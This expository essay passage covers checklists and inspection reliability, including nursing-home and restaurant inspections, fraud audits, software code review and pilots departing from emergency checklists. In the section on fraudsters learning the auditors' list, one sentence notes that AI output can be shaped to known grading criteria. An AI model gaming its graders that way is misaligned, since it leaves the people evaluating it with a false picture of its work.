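Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are. If each inspector had failed half the premises and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. A low kappa also doesn't prove the checkers are bad. In the earlier example, where 10 of the office's 100 cases were flawed, the two checkers who examined each case agreed about 81% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.31. For the two who passed everything, kappa was undefined because chance agreement was 100%.

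Kappa can be even lower in practice. Discover's *Does peer review work* reports a pooled kappa of 0.17 for journal referees' advice on whether to publish a manuscript, about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### When a formula does the weighing

The strongest evidence for fixed rules concerns how to weight information. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction combines information by a fixed formula or table, while in clinical prediction an expert combines it mentally. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining studies the two were about equal. Mechanical prediction kept its advantage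 even when the experts were more experienced.

A formula gives the same answer for the same inputs, so two people who use it without overriding it can disagree only about the inputs. An expert may weigh the same cues differently from one case to the next without noticing. Combining cues is also easier to standardize than finding them, because by then the cues have been collected, and past cases with known outcomes show how much each should count. A formula can count mouse droppings only after an inspector has found them, and it is hard to prescribe where the inspector should look because kitchens differ.

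Formulas do not always outperform judgment, even when the cues are known. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' judgment. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and ruled out the disease in more people than doctors did. The rules and the doctors mostly differed in their balance of missed cases and false alarms. The review covered a limited number of studies and tested the rules on their own, so a doctor who uses a rule as an aid may do better than either alone.

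Reviews of hospital case notes come closer to inspection, because the reviewer has to find the evidence in the file. Hutchinson and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Case Note Review Methods for Evaluating Quality and Safety in Health Care*, had staff at nine English hospitals review patients' notes in two ways. In criterion-based review, they looked for specific items of good care. In holistic review, they read the notes and rated the care overall. Reviewers from the same profession agreed with each other more when they used criteria. The intraclass correlation, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 to 0.88 for criterion-based review and 0.46 to 0.52 for holistic review.

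That is a real gain, and it makes sense, because whether the notes record a particular test is nearly a matter of fact. But when the researchers compared 20 hospitals, nearly all had high criterion scores, while their overall ratings varied more. The criteria may have made reviewers agree about care that most hospitals already gave, but the hospitals may have differed in other aspects of care. Hutchinson and colleagues recommended combining the two methods.

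Putting an item on a form may also change nothing. In 2005 King County revised its health code and put about half of the inspection items on a checklist, while inspectors had to remember the rest unaided. Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018), in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, compared violations that had stayed the same in substance across some 95,000 inspections and found no detectable effect of the checklist on what inspectors did. A reminder would not have settled the argument about the raw eggs, and perhaps the inspectors knew the code well enough that forgetting was not their main problem.

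### Thirty-one standards against several hundred rules

The clearest challenge to detailed criteria comes from nursing homes. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared inspection in the United States with inspection in Australia, which had replaced its old rules in 1987 with 31 broad standards. One standard was "The dignity of residents is respected by nursing home staff", and another required a homelike environment. The standards had no detailed instructions for checking them, and the Braithwaites expected inspectors to apply them inconsistently. They were embarrassed enough to tell American regulators that Australia still had a lot of work to do.

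The standards were tested in a sample of 50 homes. An experienced nurse inspected each home alone while the official team of two or three inspectors was also there. The two sides could not discuss the standards with each other during the visit, and they compared ratings only after each had rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. On the homelike environment, which nobody had expected inspectors to rate consistently, they gave identical ratings in 88% of homes before conferring and 94% afterwards. The reliability coefficient for total scores, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.93. Disagreements arose about equally often because the two sides had collected different information and because they had interpreted a standard differently.

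American researchers had also sent two teams to the same homes, with worse results.

| Study | Homes | Timing of the two inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50 | Same time | Identical ratings in 88% of homes on one typical standard |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of all the deficiencies found |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Same time | Both teams cited 58% of all the deficiencies found |
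| Tennessee | 21 | One day apart | Second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 44 American inspections and 59 Australian ones to find out why. By 1986 the United States had more than 500 federal standards. Later reforms cut the number and then raised it again, and with state rules included, most American inspectors had over a thousand to check, which nobody could do. One inspector said they used 10% of the state's rules repeatedly and never used most of the others.

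An Australian team of two or three spent an average of 6.5 hours in a home, or about half an hour of one inspector's time for each standard. With a thousand rules, the same team would have had about one minute for each. American teams were larger, but even three times the inspector hours would give them only three minutes per rule.

So when the inspectors noticed something wrong, they used their professional training to decide whether it deserved a citation, then searched for a rule to cite it under. The improper use of a restraint could violate rules on restraints, on following doctors' orders and on freedom of movement, and an inspector might cite one of these or several, depending on how long he or she searched. At the end, the team leader marked every remaining rule as met without reading it. One team passed a home on all its dietary rules because the food problems looked so serious that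 the team had no time to check them properly. A dietician returned two weeks later and failed the home on many of the same rules.

Detailed instructions made this worse. Inspectors who had to interview residents from a set list of questions skipped or made up the later parts when the resident tired or time ran out. An Australian team had few enough standards to discuss the evidence for every one. It then had to explain each rating to the home's managers, so if it had collected no evidence on a standard, it would find out and have to go back for some. Braithwaite and Braithwaite call it a reliability paradox that each new rule may be clearer than the broad one it replaces while the inspection as a whole becomes less consistent.

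The figures in the table are not directly comparable, though, because the Australian figure counts agreement that a standard is met and the American figures count only deficiencies. In Wisconsin, about 402 of the 437 deficiencies were cited by only one team. If the teams were checking 500 rules in each of the 20 homes, they made 10,000 decisions and agreed on 96% of them, which is higher than the Australian figure.

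Kappa corrects for chance agreement. If each of the Wisconsin teams cited about the same number of deficiencies, chance agreement would have been about 95%, because both teams passed nearly everything, and kappa would have been about 0.13. Australian homes in the study met an average of 18 of the 31 standards. If 88% agreement was typical, and the two kinds of failing rating count as one, kappa was about 0.75. The correction leaves a large Australian advantage.

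The timing is a more serious problem. In New York and Massachusetts, where both teams were in the home together, the independent team found 84% of the deficiencies that the state team found. On the same assumptions as before, the Australian figure would be about 86%. The American independent teams also cited many deficiencies that the state teams had missed, so overall agreement was still lower than in Australia, but the gap is much smaller than the Wisconsin study suggests. A delay between visits doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though. Homes generally use the time to correct faults, yet in Tennessee the second team found twice as many as the first.

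The two countries differed in much more than the number of rules. Australian homes were smaller, and 93% of their directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. Australia's standards were broad as well as few, and its inspections relied more on talking to residents, so the comparison can't show which of these features produced the agreement. The comparison also covered inspectors within two Australian states, and the researchers suspected serious inconsistency between states. They concede that their hypothesis "may simply not be true".

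A study from Wisconsin avoids some of these difficulties because it stayed within one state. Pairs of nursing-home professionals rated homes on 11 criteria and reached a reliability of 0.78 in a pilot with nine homes. In other homes, their scores had almost no correlation (0.12) with the number of deficiencies that government inspectors cited. The study supports the view that people can judge nursing homes consistently with a short list, although the raters worked for a research project and had no other rules to enforce. Evidence from other industries is thin. A review published by the UK government found little systematic research comparing goal-based and rule-based regulation, and noted that most regulators mix the two.

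### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

King County tried a different remedy and, unlike the nursing-home researchers, had a control group. In a trial that began in 2014, its health department randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to spend one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. The pair took turns leading inspections, and each scored the restaurant independently. The group then met weekly to discuss the violations that had caused the most confusion.

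*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that pairs of inspectors looking at the same kitchen at the same time cited major items differently in 60% of inspections. They often agreed about the risk to food but not about whether the code called for a citation. The model food code is nearly 800 pages long.

The 60% may suggest more disagreement than there is, because a pair counts as differing if they disagree on even one item in an inspection. If a form had 25 major items and two inspectors agreed on each of them 96% of the time, they would still differ on at least one item in 64% of inspections (1 − 0.96²⁵). Inspectors can therefore agree about most of the form and still produce unequal results, which matters to a restaurant owner if the one item on which they differ decides the rating.

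The trial's main results come from more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both groups did alone. Inspectors in the paired group detected 17% to 19% more violations than the control group. Ho explains that the rise came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so differences between inspectors shrank. This is good evidence that working alongside a colleague changes how people inspect. The department also used the disagreements to write clearer standards for the items that inspectors scored least consistently, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of the conversations from that of better criteria. It does suggest that it is sensible for an organization to find out where its checkers disagree before it writes more rules.

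Nobody knew how many violations the kitchens really had. The reluctant inspectors may have begun to catch real hazards, or they may have adopted their stricter colleagues' habit of citing trivial ones. Becky Elias, who managed the county's food program, wrote the account with Ho. Both had led the project, so they had an interest in its success.

Substantial differences remained, and Public Health – Seattle & King County's *Two heads are better than one* (2016) acknowledged that inconsistency "can never be completely eliminated". The county therefore designed its restaurant grades to depend less on which inspector visited. Each grade is based on a restaurant's average score over four routine inspections, compared with the scores of other restaurants in the same postal area. Since the county assigns inspectors mostly by postal area, a strict inspector's restaurants are largely compared with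 one another.

Ho and Elias report that inspectors cited fewer critical violations as the county introduced the grades. But an independent team that watched how staff handled food, and gave restaurants no report, found no appreciable change in the risks. The inspectors had apparently become more reluctant to record a violation once it could lower a restaurant's grade.

### The same inspector later in the day

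One inspector can also apply the same form differently from hour to hour. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) examined thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited about 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection of the day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. They cited 5.1% fewer when an inspection risked running past the end of their usual shift. If the decline compounds steadily, the fifth restaurant of the day gets about 12% fewer citations than if it had been inspected first.

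Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor compliance, or one whose compliance had worsened. These estimates come from past records, so they are reliable only if the analysis properly accounted for which restaurants inspectors visit late in the day or after a bad one. The time of day also has a modest effect compared with the differences between inspectors, and in New York a restaurant would have gained far more from a lenient inspector than from a tired one.

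More detailed criteria would probably do little about tiredness, since an inspector who wants to go home can hurry through a precise form as easily as a vague one. Managers could instead schedule fewer visits late in the day or send inspectors to the riskiest kitchens first. Pairing inspectors would not reveal the problem, because two people who have spent the day together are equally tired and have come from the same restaurant, so they may agree perfectly while missing the same violations.

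### Agreement on the wrong answer

In the 1980s New York State inspected nursing homes using detailed instructions. Inspectors were to decide whether a resident's bedsore was improving by reading the resident's chart. When evaluators tested the system, one inspector also watched staff care for the sore, and found that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. Braithwaite and Braithwaite recount that the evaluators recorded the resulting disagreement as a failure to follow the protocol.

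The evaluators were right that it lowered reliability. If both inspectors had stopped at the chart, they would have agreed but been wrong about the resident. The evaluators could have raised agreement by forbidding inspectors to look at the sore or by requiring all of them to look. Only the second change would have made the verdicts more valid, and the evaluators could not have used a kappa calculated from the verdicts to choose between the two.

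Disagreement between checkers is also sometimes desirable. The philosopher Carole Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that low agreement among expert reviewers can reflect appropriate differences in judgment. For instance, a journal editor who sends a paper to a statistician and a surgeon may get opposite recommendations because each examined a part the other can't assess. Requiring both to score the same criteria might make them agree more but give the editor less information.

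Broad standards can just as easily produce agreement between checkers who have missed the same problem. American inspectors had to watch staff give residents their medicines and count the mistakes, and they often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors had no such instruction, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that the Australian visits reliably missed these errors. An Australian team and an independent nurse could therefore agree on a high rating for a home where residents were getting the wrong medicines.

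## Problems that are not on the list

American nursing-home inspectors watched staff give out medicines and caught errors that Australian inspectors missed, but they couldn't spend that time talking to residents. Every list similarly makes a checker more likely to find the faults it names, but may make the checker less likely to find others.

### How a list narrows a search

The simplest reason is time. An auditor who has eight hours for a set of accounts and spends six of them on a questionnaire has two left to follow up an odd payment.

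A list can also make a search feel complete. Someone checking accounts may naturally feel that the job is over after answering the last of 40 questions, whereas someone without a list has no obvious place to stop and may keep reading until nothing seems strange.

Some checkers assume from the start that the list is the whole job. A new auditor who receives a form with 40 questions may assume that more experienced people chose them and left out nothing important. The auditor may then think that a concern that fits none of the questions is someone else's responsibility.

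The cause matters because the remedies differ. Allowing ten hours instead of eight helps an auditor who ran out of time, but not one who thinks the job ends at question 40.

### Seventy listed faults or forty

Suppose a checker finds 50% of all faults without a list. With a list, the same checker finds 80% of the listed faults but only 20% of the unlisted ones. These rates are hypothetical.

| Listed faults in every 100 | Found without the list | Found with the list |
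|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 56 listed + 6 unlisted = 62 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 listed + 10 unlisted = 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 32 listed + 12 unlisted = 44 |

The list helps when it covers more than half of the faults that occur, and does harm when it covers less. An airline's list probably covers well over half of the faults in aircraft settings, since a cockpit has a fixed number of switches and designers know which ones matter. A factory's list for a new process may cover well under half.

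An organization can easily misjudge how much its list covers, because its records come from checkers who used the list. In the bottom row, 32 of the 44 recorded faults are on the list, so a manager who reads the records would conclude that the list covers 73% of what goes wrong, when it covers 40%. The unlisted faults that the checkers missed may turn up later as complaints or accidents, or nobody may ever trace them.

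Counting faults also treats them all as equally serious. Suppose 70 faults are listed and 30 are not, and each listed fault does one unit of harm while each unlisted fault does three. The total harm is 160 units (70 + 30 × 3). The unaided checker prevents 80 units and the checker with the list prevents only 74 (56 + 6 × 3), despite finding more faults. But the listed faults may instead be the more harmful ones, because people who write lists usually start with the worst faults they know of.

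### Auditors looking for fraud

In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, Karen Pincus (1989) tested a kind of checklist that many audit firms used. A "red flags" questionnaire lists warning signs of fraud, such as managers under heavy pressure to meet a profit forecast. Pincus had 137 auditors assess the risk of fraud, some with a questionnaire and some without. One case involved fraud and the other did not. The two groups gave similar ratings in the honest case, but in the fraud case the auditors without the questionnaire did better because they rated the risk higher.

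Narrowed attention can't easily explain this, because the auditors with the questionnaire had considered a wider range of warning signs and still worried less. A likelier explanation is that the reassuring answers diluted the worrying ones. If 36 of an auditor's 40 answers are harmless, the other four may seem minor, whereas an auditor who noticed only those four signs has no harmless answers to weigh against them. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, found something similar among senior auditors. When they received irrelevant information about a client, those using a decision aid lowered their fraud ratings more than those without one.

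Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud. The auditors rated the risk and then planned the audit. Only some had a standard risk checklist, arranged under the headings of a US auditing standard, and only some had a standard audit programme, which is a ready-made set of procedures.

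The auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it. Those with the standard programme planned procedures that were less effective against the fraud, judged by a benchmark validated by a panel of experts. They were also no more willing to consult a fraud specialist, although doing so might have made up for the weaker plan. A ready-made programme could narrow an auditor's thinking because adjusting a plan takes less effort than asking how this particular client might be cheating.

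Because this case involved fraud, a tool that simply made auditors less suspicious would have looked bad in the experiment but good in a sample of honest companies. Pincus's study partly answers that objection, because her questionnaire brought no clear advantage in the case without fraud. Asare and Wright also found that auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures, though they were more inclined to consult a specialist. So even a checklist that produced perfect risk ratings might do little for the audit unless it also led auditors to consult one.

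The most direct evidence of narrowing comes from *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes* (Seow, 2011). The experiment compared two versions of a computerized aid that prompts users with possible problems. Users of the more restrictive version, which forced them to fit their way of working to the software, were worse at identifying problems that the aid had not prompted. The comparison can't show whether either version is better than no aid, but it suggests that the design of a list affects how much it narrows the search. A form that lets users skip ahead, go back and add lines may do less harm than one that requires answers in a fixed order. *The Effects Of Decision Aid Structural Restrictiveness On Cognitive Load* describes a similar pattern in other accounting research, where restrictive systems harmed decisions that needed knowledge from outside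 the system.

### When the person being checked knows the list

Fraud is hard to catch with any checklist because the person being checked may know what is on it. Unlike a pilot who forgets the flaps, a dishonest finance director can choose something that the checklist omits. Auditing standards are public, some finance directors used to be auditors, and a company that has had the same auditors for ten years knows which documents they will ask for.

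In the example above, a checker with the list finds 62 of 100 faults when 70 are listed. Suppose the 100 faults are frauds, and the people behind 20 of the 70 listed ones switch to methods that the list doesn't cover. The checker now finds 50, no more than without the list. If all 70 switch, the checker finds only 20, while an unaided checker would still find 50. The share of faults that the list covers therefore falls as people learn the list. People who grade AI systems meet a related problem when the output is shaped to known criteria.

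The list may still do some good. If it closes off the easiest ways to cheat, some people will give up and others will have to try something riskier. The questions about bank statements are worth keeping even though clever fraudsters expect them, because many fraudsters are not that clever.

There is some evidence that the usual checks are the weaker ones. NC State's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the benchmarks auditors most commonly compare with a company's accounts were less effective at identifying fraud than less common ones. Managers may have learned to make their accounts look right against the usual benchmarks, or auditors may have settled on poor ones.

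Asking auditors how the managers would cheat may work better than giving them a longer list. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* reports an experiment that prompted auditors to link the warning signs and odd figures to what the client's managers wanted to achieve. Auditors who did this identified more of the relevant fraud risks. Asare and Wright also call for more strategic reasoning where the risk is high. Such a prompt is still a written instruction, but a manager who has read it can't easily predict what the auditor will think of.

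### Reviewers looking for faults in software

Most software faults are honest mistakes, and researchers can plant a known number of them, so the effect of a checklist should be easier to see. In the best-known experiment, published in 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili asked teams of three to find faults in requirements documents, which are written before a program and state what it must do. Some reviewers had no guidance, some had a checklist, and others had a scenario, which is a procedure for finding one class of fault.

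Each reviewer in a scenario team had a different scenario, so that together they covered the document. One scenario dealt with faults in the data, another with incorrect functions, and a third with missing or ambiguous functions. A reviewer with the data scenario might list every quantity in the document and check that its units and limits are the same wherever it appears.

Teams with scenarios found roughly 35% more faults than the others. Porter's summary for the University of Maryland adds that scenario reviewers were better at finding the faults their scenario targeted and no worse at finding the rest. Reviewers with checklists did no better than reviewers without guidance. These results don't fit the arithmetic above, in which a checker finds more of the listed faults but fewer of the others.

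Porter and his colleagues had expected this because both ordinary methods give every reviewer the same general responsibility. Three people with the same checklist tend to find and miss the same faults. A checklist also lists what to look for but not how to look for it. A reviewer can answer yes to "Are the units consistent?" in a second, whereas listing the quantities takes long enough to notice an inconsistency.

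The first subjects were 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with about 20 professional developers from Lucent Technologies, and reviewers using scenarios again did better. Porter's summary describes later replications by other groups as consistent with the original findings, but at least one was not. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped reviewers do better. They reported difficulties in applying the materials to people with a different culture and different skills, which may explain the different result. If so, scenarios are harder to transfer to new groups of reviewers than they seem.

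Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, pointed out that most experiments had compared a general checklist with specific scenarios, which both narrowed each reviewer's task and told the reviewer how to do it. They gave 43 graduate students either a scenario or a checklist with the same narrow focus. They found no evidence that the step-by-step guidance made a difference, and the students preferred the checklists. With a group of that size, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, an organization that wants to try narrower tasks with little effort could start by splitting one long checklist among three reviewers.

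Other kinds of scenario have done better. In usage-based reading, reviewers follow the tasks a user would carry out with the program, starting with the most important. In *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading*, Thelin, Andersson and colleagues (2004) confirmed an earlier finding that these reviewers found more of the faults that matter most to users than reviewers with a checklist did. This result is useful because reviewers can find many faults and still have looked for the wrong ones.

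### What a security checklist added

Programmers now mostly review small code changes alone, on a screen, so older results may not carry over. For *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review one such change online, most of them with at least three years of professional experience. The change contained two security weaknesses: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a risky choice of encryption method.

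The researchers gave one group no special instructions and told a second to look for security problems. The third group got that same instruction and a checklist derived from a popular guide to secure code review. The fourth got the instruction and a shorter checklist tailored to this change and its two weaknesses.

The instruction alone made reviewers eight times as likely to detect the weaknesses, and neither checklist significantly improved on it. The tailored list's failure is surprising because its writers already knew the answers, and no real organization could write a better one. The software warned reviewers about unanswered items, so they can't simply have overlooked them, although they could have ticked them without checking. With only about 38 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

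These reviewers apparently could recognize the weaknesses but weren't looking for them. Braz and colleagues had seen signs of this in an earlier experiment, in which many developers who missed a vulnerability found it after being told it was there. They also describe a study in which 40 students wrote code to store passwords. Of the 20 who were explicitly told to store the passwords securely, 12 did, and none of the students whose instructions left out security did.

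The arithmetic above unrealistically assumes that an unaided checker finds half of everything. The unaided reviewers behaved more as if they had a mental list that left out security. A written list can prompt checkers who have fallen into habits to look for more kinds of problems, though it may narrow the search of those with an open mind.

Whether guidance about where to look helps may depend on how hard the task is. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance* (2022), Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had developers do three reviews with no guidance, a checklist, or a guided checklist that also set the order of the work. The guided checklist did best in the simple review, while the plain checklist was more useful in the complex one. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, that the guided checklist "limits the individual approach" when the task is complex.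 This matches Seow's result on restrictive aids.

The magazine's headline, *Checklists make for better software*, overstates the evidence. The researchers found no strong relationship between the guidance and how well people reviewed. Most participants had little code review experience, and experts might gain less from a list or resent it more.

Other results are mixed too. Braz and colleagues cite one study in which undergraduates with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms, and three that found no significant difference between checklists and unguided reading. Overall, the software experiments give little sign that checklists make people miss unlisted faults, and more often suggest that checklists don't help people find the listed ones. The evidence that checklists narrow attention comes mainly from the audit experiments, where the tools were longer and the problem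 took more interpretation.

### Ways to widen the search

The easiest remedy is an open item, where the checker records any problem that the other items do not name. It adds only one line to a form, and developers can put the same line in an AI reviewer's rubric. Even a modest effect would be worthwhile. If an open item raised the catch rate for unlisted faults from 20% to 30% in the example above, the list would break even with 40 listed faults instead of 50.

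"Anything else?" is the easiest question on any form to answer with a no. It usually comes last, when the checker wants to leave, and it doesn't name anything a colleague could verify. The surgical checklist has a similar open question about the anaesthetist's concerns, and the Colorado teams skipped it far more often than they skipped confirming the patient's identity.

A more specific question may work better. The security instruction in the code review experiment named an area of concern and left the reviewers to think of the faults. A restaurant form could similarly ask what in this kitchen is most likely to make someone ill, even if it breaks no rule. Having to write down an answer would make the inspector think of one. In a spotless kitchen the answers could be trivial, so the form should state that an answer here does not count as a violation.

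Scenarios go further, because they replace the list with a procedure for the reviewer to follow. A reviewer who has to trace an order from the customer's click to the delivery may find faults that no one thought to list. The reviewer also produces notes or a table, which are harder to fake than a tick. But somebody has to write a scenario for each kind of document, reviewers have to learn it, and replications have produced different results on how much scenarios help. Scenarios suit a team that reviews the same kind of work every week better than one whose work keeps changing.

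Another option is for the checker to examine the case before opening the list, write down what seems wrong, and then use the list to catch anything missed. None of the experiments described here tested that order. Searching freely first makes sense for someone new to the list, but a checker who has used the same form for years will probably search in the order of the form anyway. A checker in a hurry will also cut the free search short, because it has no blanks to fill in.

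An organization with two checkers can separate the two kinds of search by giving only one checker the list. The table uses the rates from the earlier example, counts a fault as found if either checker finds it, and assumes the checkers miss faults independently.

| Two checkers | Found when 70 of 100 faults are listed | Found when 40 of 100 are listed |
|---|---|---|
| Both without the list | 75 | 75 |
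| Both with the list | 78 | 60 |
| One with the list, one without | 81 | 72 |

The mixed pair does best when the list covers most faults and falls only slightly behind when it doesn't. It is therefore a sensible choice for an organization that doesn't know how much its list covers, provided it can afford a second checker. In practice, both checkers will tend to miss the same difficult faults, so the figures would be lower in every row.

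The last remedy is to revise the list whenever a fault gets through. This addresses known gaps directly, and many lists grow this way. In the example, adding an item that covers one more fault in every 100 raises that fault's chance of detection from 20% to 80%, so the checker finds 0.6 more faults per 100. But the checker also has one more line to read, and if the extra length lowers the catch rate for the 71 listed faults by just 0.85 percentage points, the gain disappears. The first few revisions probably cover common faults and are worth making. Later ones tend to cover rarer faults, while each added item requires about the same amount of attention or more.

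One more item seldom looks like a burden, and adding one is hard to oppose after an embarrassing failure. American nursing-home inspectors ended up with more than a thousand rules after many such additions. People who revise a list should therefore also look for items to delete, starting with those that duplicate another reliable check. Items that guard against rare disasters are harder to judge, because an item that has caught nothing in five years may be useless or may cover a fault that occurs once every ten years.

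## When checkers may depart from the procedure

A checker who finds a fault that no item covers can record it under an open item. Knowing what to do is harder when the procedure itself seems wrong, because it prescribes a useless step or leads to a verdict the checker doesn't believe. Departing from the procedure in such a case is an override. Organizations disagree about who may override what, partly because they disagree about what procedures are for.

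### Two views of rules

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposing views. In one, managers set fixed and comprehensive limits on what workers may do, and treat violations as bad behaviour to suppress. In the other, rules are local and keep changing, workers are the experts, and much of their competence is the ability to adapt rules to circumstances. French safety specialists similarly distinguish "rule-based safety", which comes from careful design and compliance, from "managed safety", which comes from skilled staff who can handle the unexpected. FonCSI, a foundation for industrial safety, held a seminar on this distinction in 2022.

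*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes aircraft mechanics who lack the right part or tool, or who have half an hour to fix several problems before the next flight. Their supervisors take a sign-off to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite these constraints.

Dekker argues that workers face a double bind. If they stick to the rules when the situation calls for something else, they may cause an accident and be blamed for inflexibility. If they adapt the rules without knowing enough, they may also cause an accident, and be blamed for breaking them. Threats of punishment make workers more likely to stick to the rules for too long, because they wait for stronger evidence before departing from them, and in an emergency they may not have time to wait. Giving workers more freedom without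 more skill makes them more likely to adapt the rules badly. Dekker wants organizations to find out why practice differs from the written procedure, and to train people to judge when and how to adapt it. For example, an airline might teach pilots which tasks to drop first when they have too much to do. But he concedes that how to teach this skill in general "remains elusive".

His main example is Swissair flight 111, which crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 after a fire on board, killing all 229 people. The co-pilot suggested descending quickly and dumping fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on working through the smoke and fire checklists, which would have taken 20 to 30 minutes. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire. The checklists were far too long, but departing from them would probably not have saved the people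 on board. Canada's investigators calculated that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had started down at the first unusual smell.

Dekker also points out that investigators often find that people broke rules before an accident, but people break the same rules on days when nothing goes wrong, so the violation may not have caused the accident. His own cases have the same weakness, because he chose disasters in which people had followed a rule. Neither kind of example shows how often departing from a procedure helps. Two well-investigated emergencies at least show in detail which procedures the crews followed, what they changed and what happened as a result.

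### Both engines out at 3,000 feet

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, hit a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust. The aircraft had climbed to only about 3,060 feet, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. About three and a half minutes after the strike, the captain ditched it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

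The crew began by following procedure. Seventeen seconds after the strike, the captain called for the checklist for dual-engine failure, which the first officer already had out. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) found that this was the most suitable checklist the crew had, but Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where it thought such failures were most likely. The checklist was three pages long, partly because Airbus had added the ditching procedure in 2005 so that crews wouldn't have to switch between checklists. The crew completed about a third of it and never reached the part on ditching.

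Some of the work the pilots did complete was useless. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds, about a sixth of the time they had, trying to relight the engines as the checklist prescribed. The engines were still burning fuel but were too badly damaged for the pilots to restore thrust, and no instrument showed this.

The captain's most valuable departure from the checklist was to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, within seconds of the strike. The checklist included this step, but further down than the crew got, so they would not have started the unit if they had taken the items in order. The NTSB concluded that starting it kept the aircraft supplied with electricity and preserved the automatic protection against a stall.

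The captain did less well with the airspeed, which the unread part of the list also covered. He remembered flying at the recommended speed, but the flight recorder showed that he was slower for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. The low speed contributed to a hard landing, at more than three times the descent rate assumed in the aircraft's ditching certification, and to the damage that let water in. Few pilots could have met the certified rate without engine power, and the low-speed warning did not sound because the ground-proximity warnings took priority. Still, even a very experienced captain under stress can lose track of a number that a checklist would have given him.

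The pilots could not have decided where to land by following a checklist. In later simulations, pilots could reach an airport only if they turned towards it immediately after the strike. They failed in the one attempt that allowed 35 seconds to understand the problem and decide what to do.

Although the captain's departure from the checklist had worked, the NTSB's main remedy was to ask regulators to require a better one, written for losing both engines at low altitude. A NASA witness also suggested building "gates" into emergency checklists, such as an instruction to skip to step 27 if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. A gate lets designers decide in advance when part of a checklist no longer applies, so that a pilot doesn't have to work it out in seconds. But designers must foresee the situation, and nobody at Airbus had considered writing a checklist for this one.

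### Fifty minutes of messages

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had more time and far more procedures. On 4 November 2010, four minutes after their Airbus A380 left Singapore with 469 people on board, a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines. Fragments went through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. The aircraft's monitoring system, which detects faults and displays the procedure for each in order of priority, began to show one message after another. *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2013) reconstructs how the crew dealt with them.

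The pilots first considered turning straight back. Because they could still control the aircraft and had plenty of fuel, they chose to circle near the airport while they worked through the messages, and they kept reviewing that choice. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes.

At one point the crew doubted the warning system because it reported trouble in a hydraulic system powered by the two engines on the right wing, although all the damage seemed to be on the left. They checked the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed what they saw, and decided that the warning system was probably working. They then carried out the procedures as displayed. Airbus later confirmed that every message had reflected a real condition of the aircraft. If the crew had acted on their first suspicion, they would have ignored correct information about a badly damaged aircraft.

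They did decline to transfer any more fuel between tanks when further fuel messages appeared, because they didn't know whether the fuel system was intact. They had good reason to hold back, since the second officer had gone into the cabin and seen fuel streaming from the left wing, which the messages might not account for. The choice was also fairly safe, because pilots in later simulations could control the aircraft at every fuel imbalance they tried.

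The landing calculation also called for judgment. The crew entered the runway, the weather, nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight into a computer program, which returned no result because the distance it calculated was longer than the runway. The aircraft was about 41 tonnes heavier than the weight they had entered, and when they entered its actual weight, the program showed that they could stop with 100 metres to spare.

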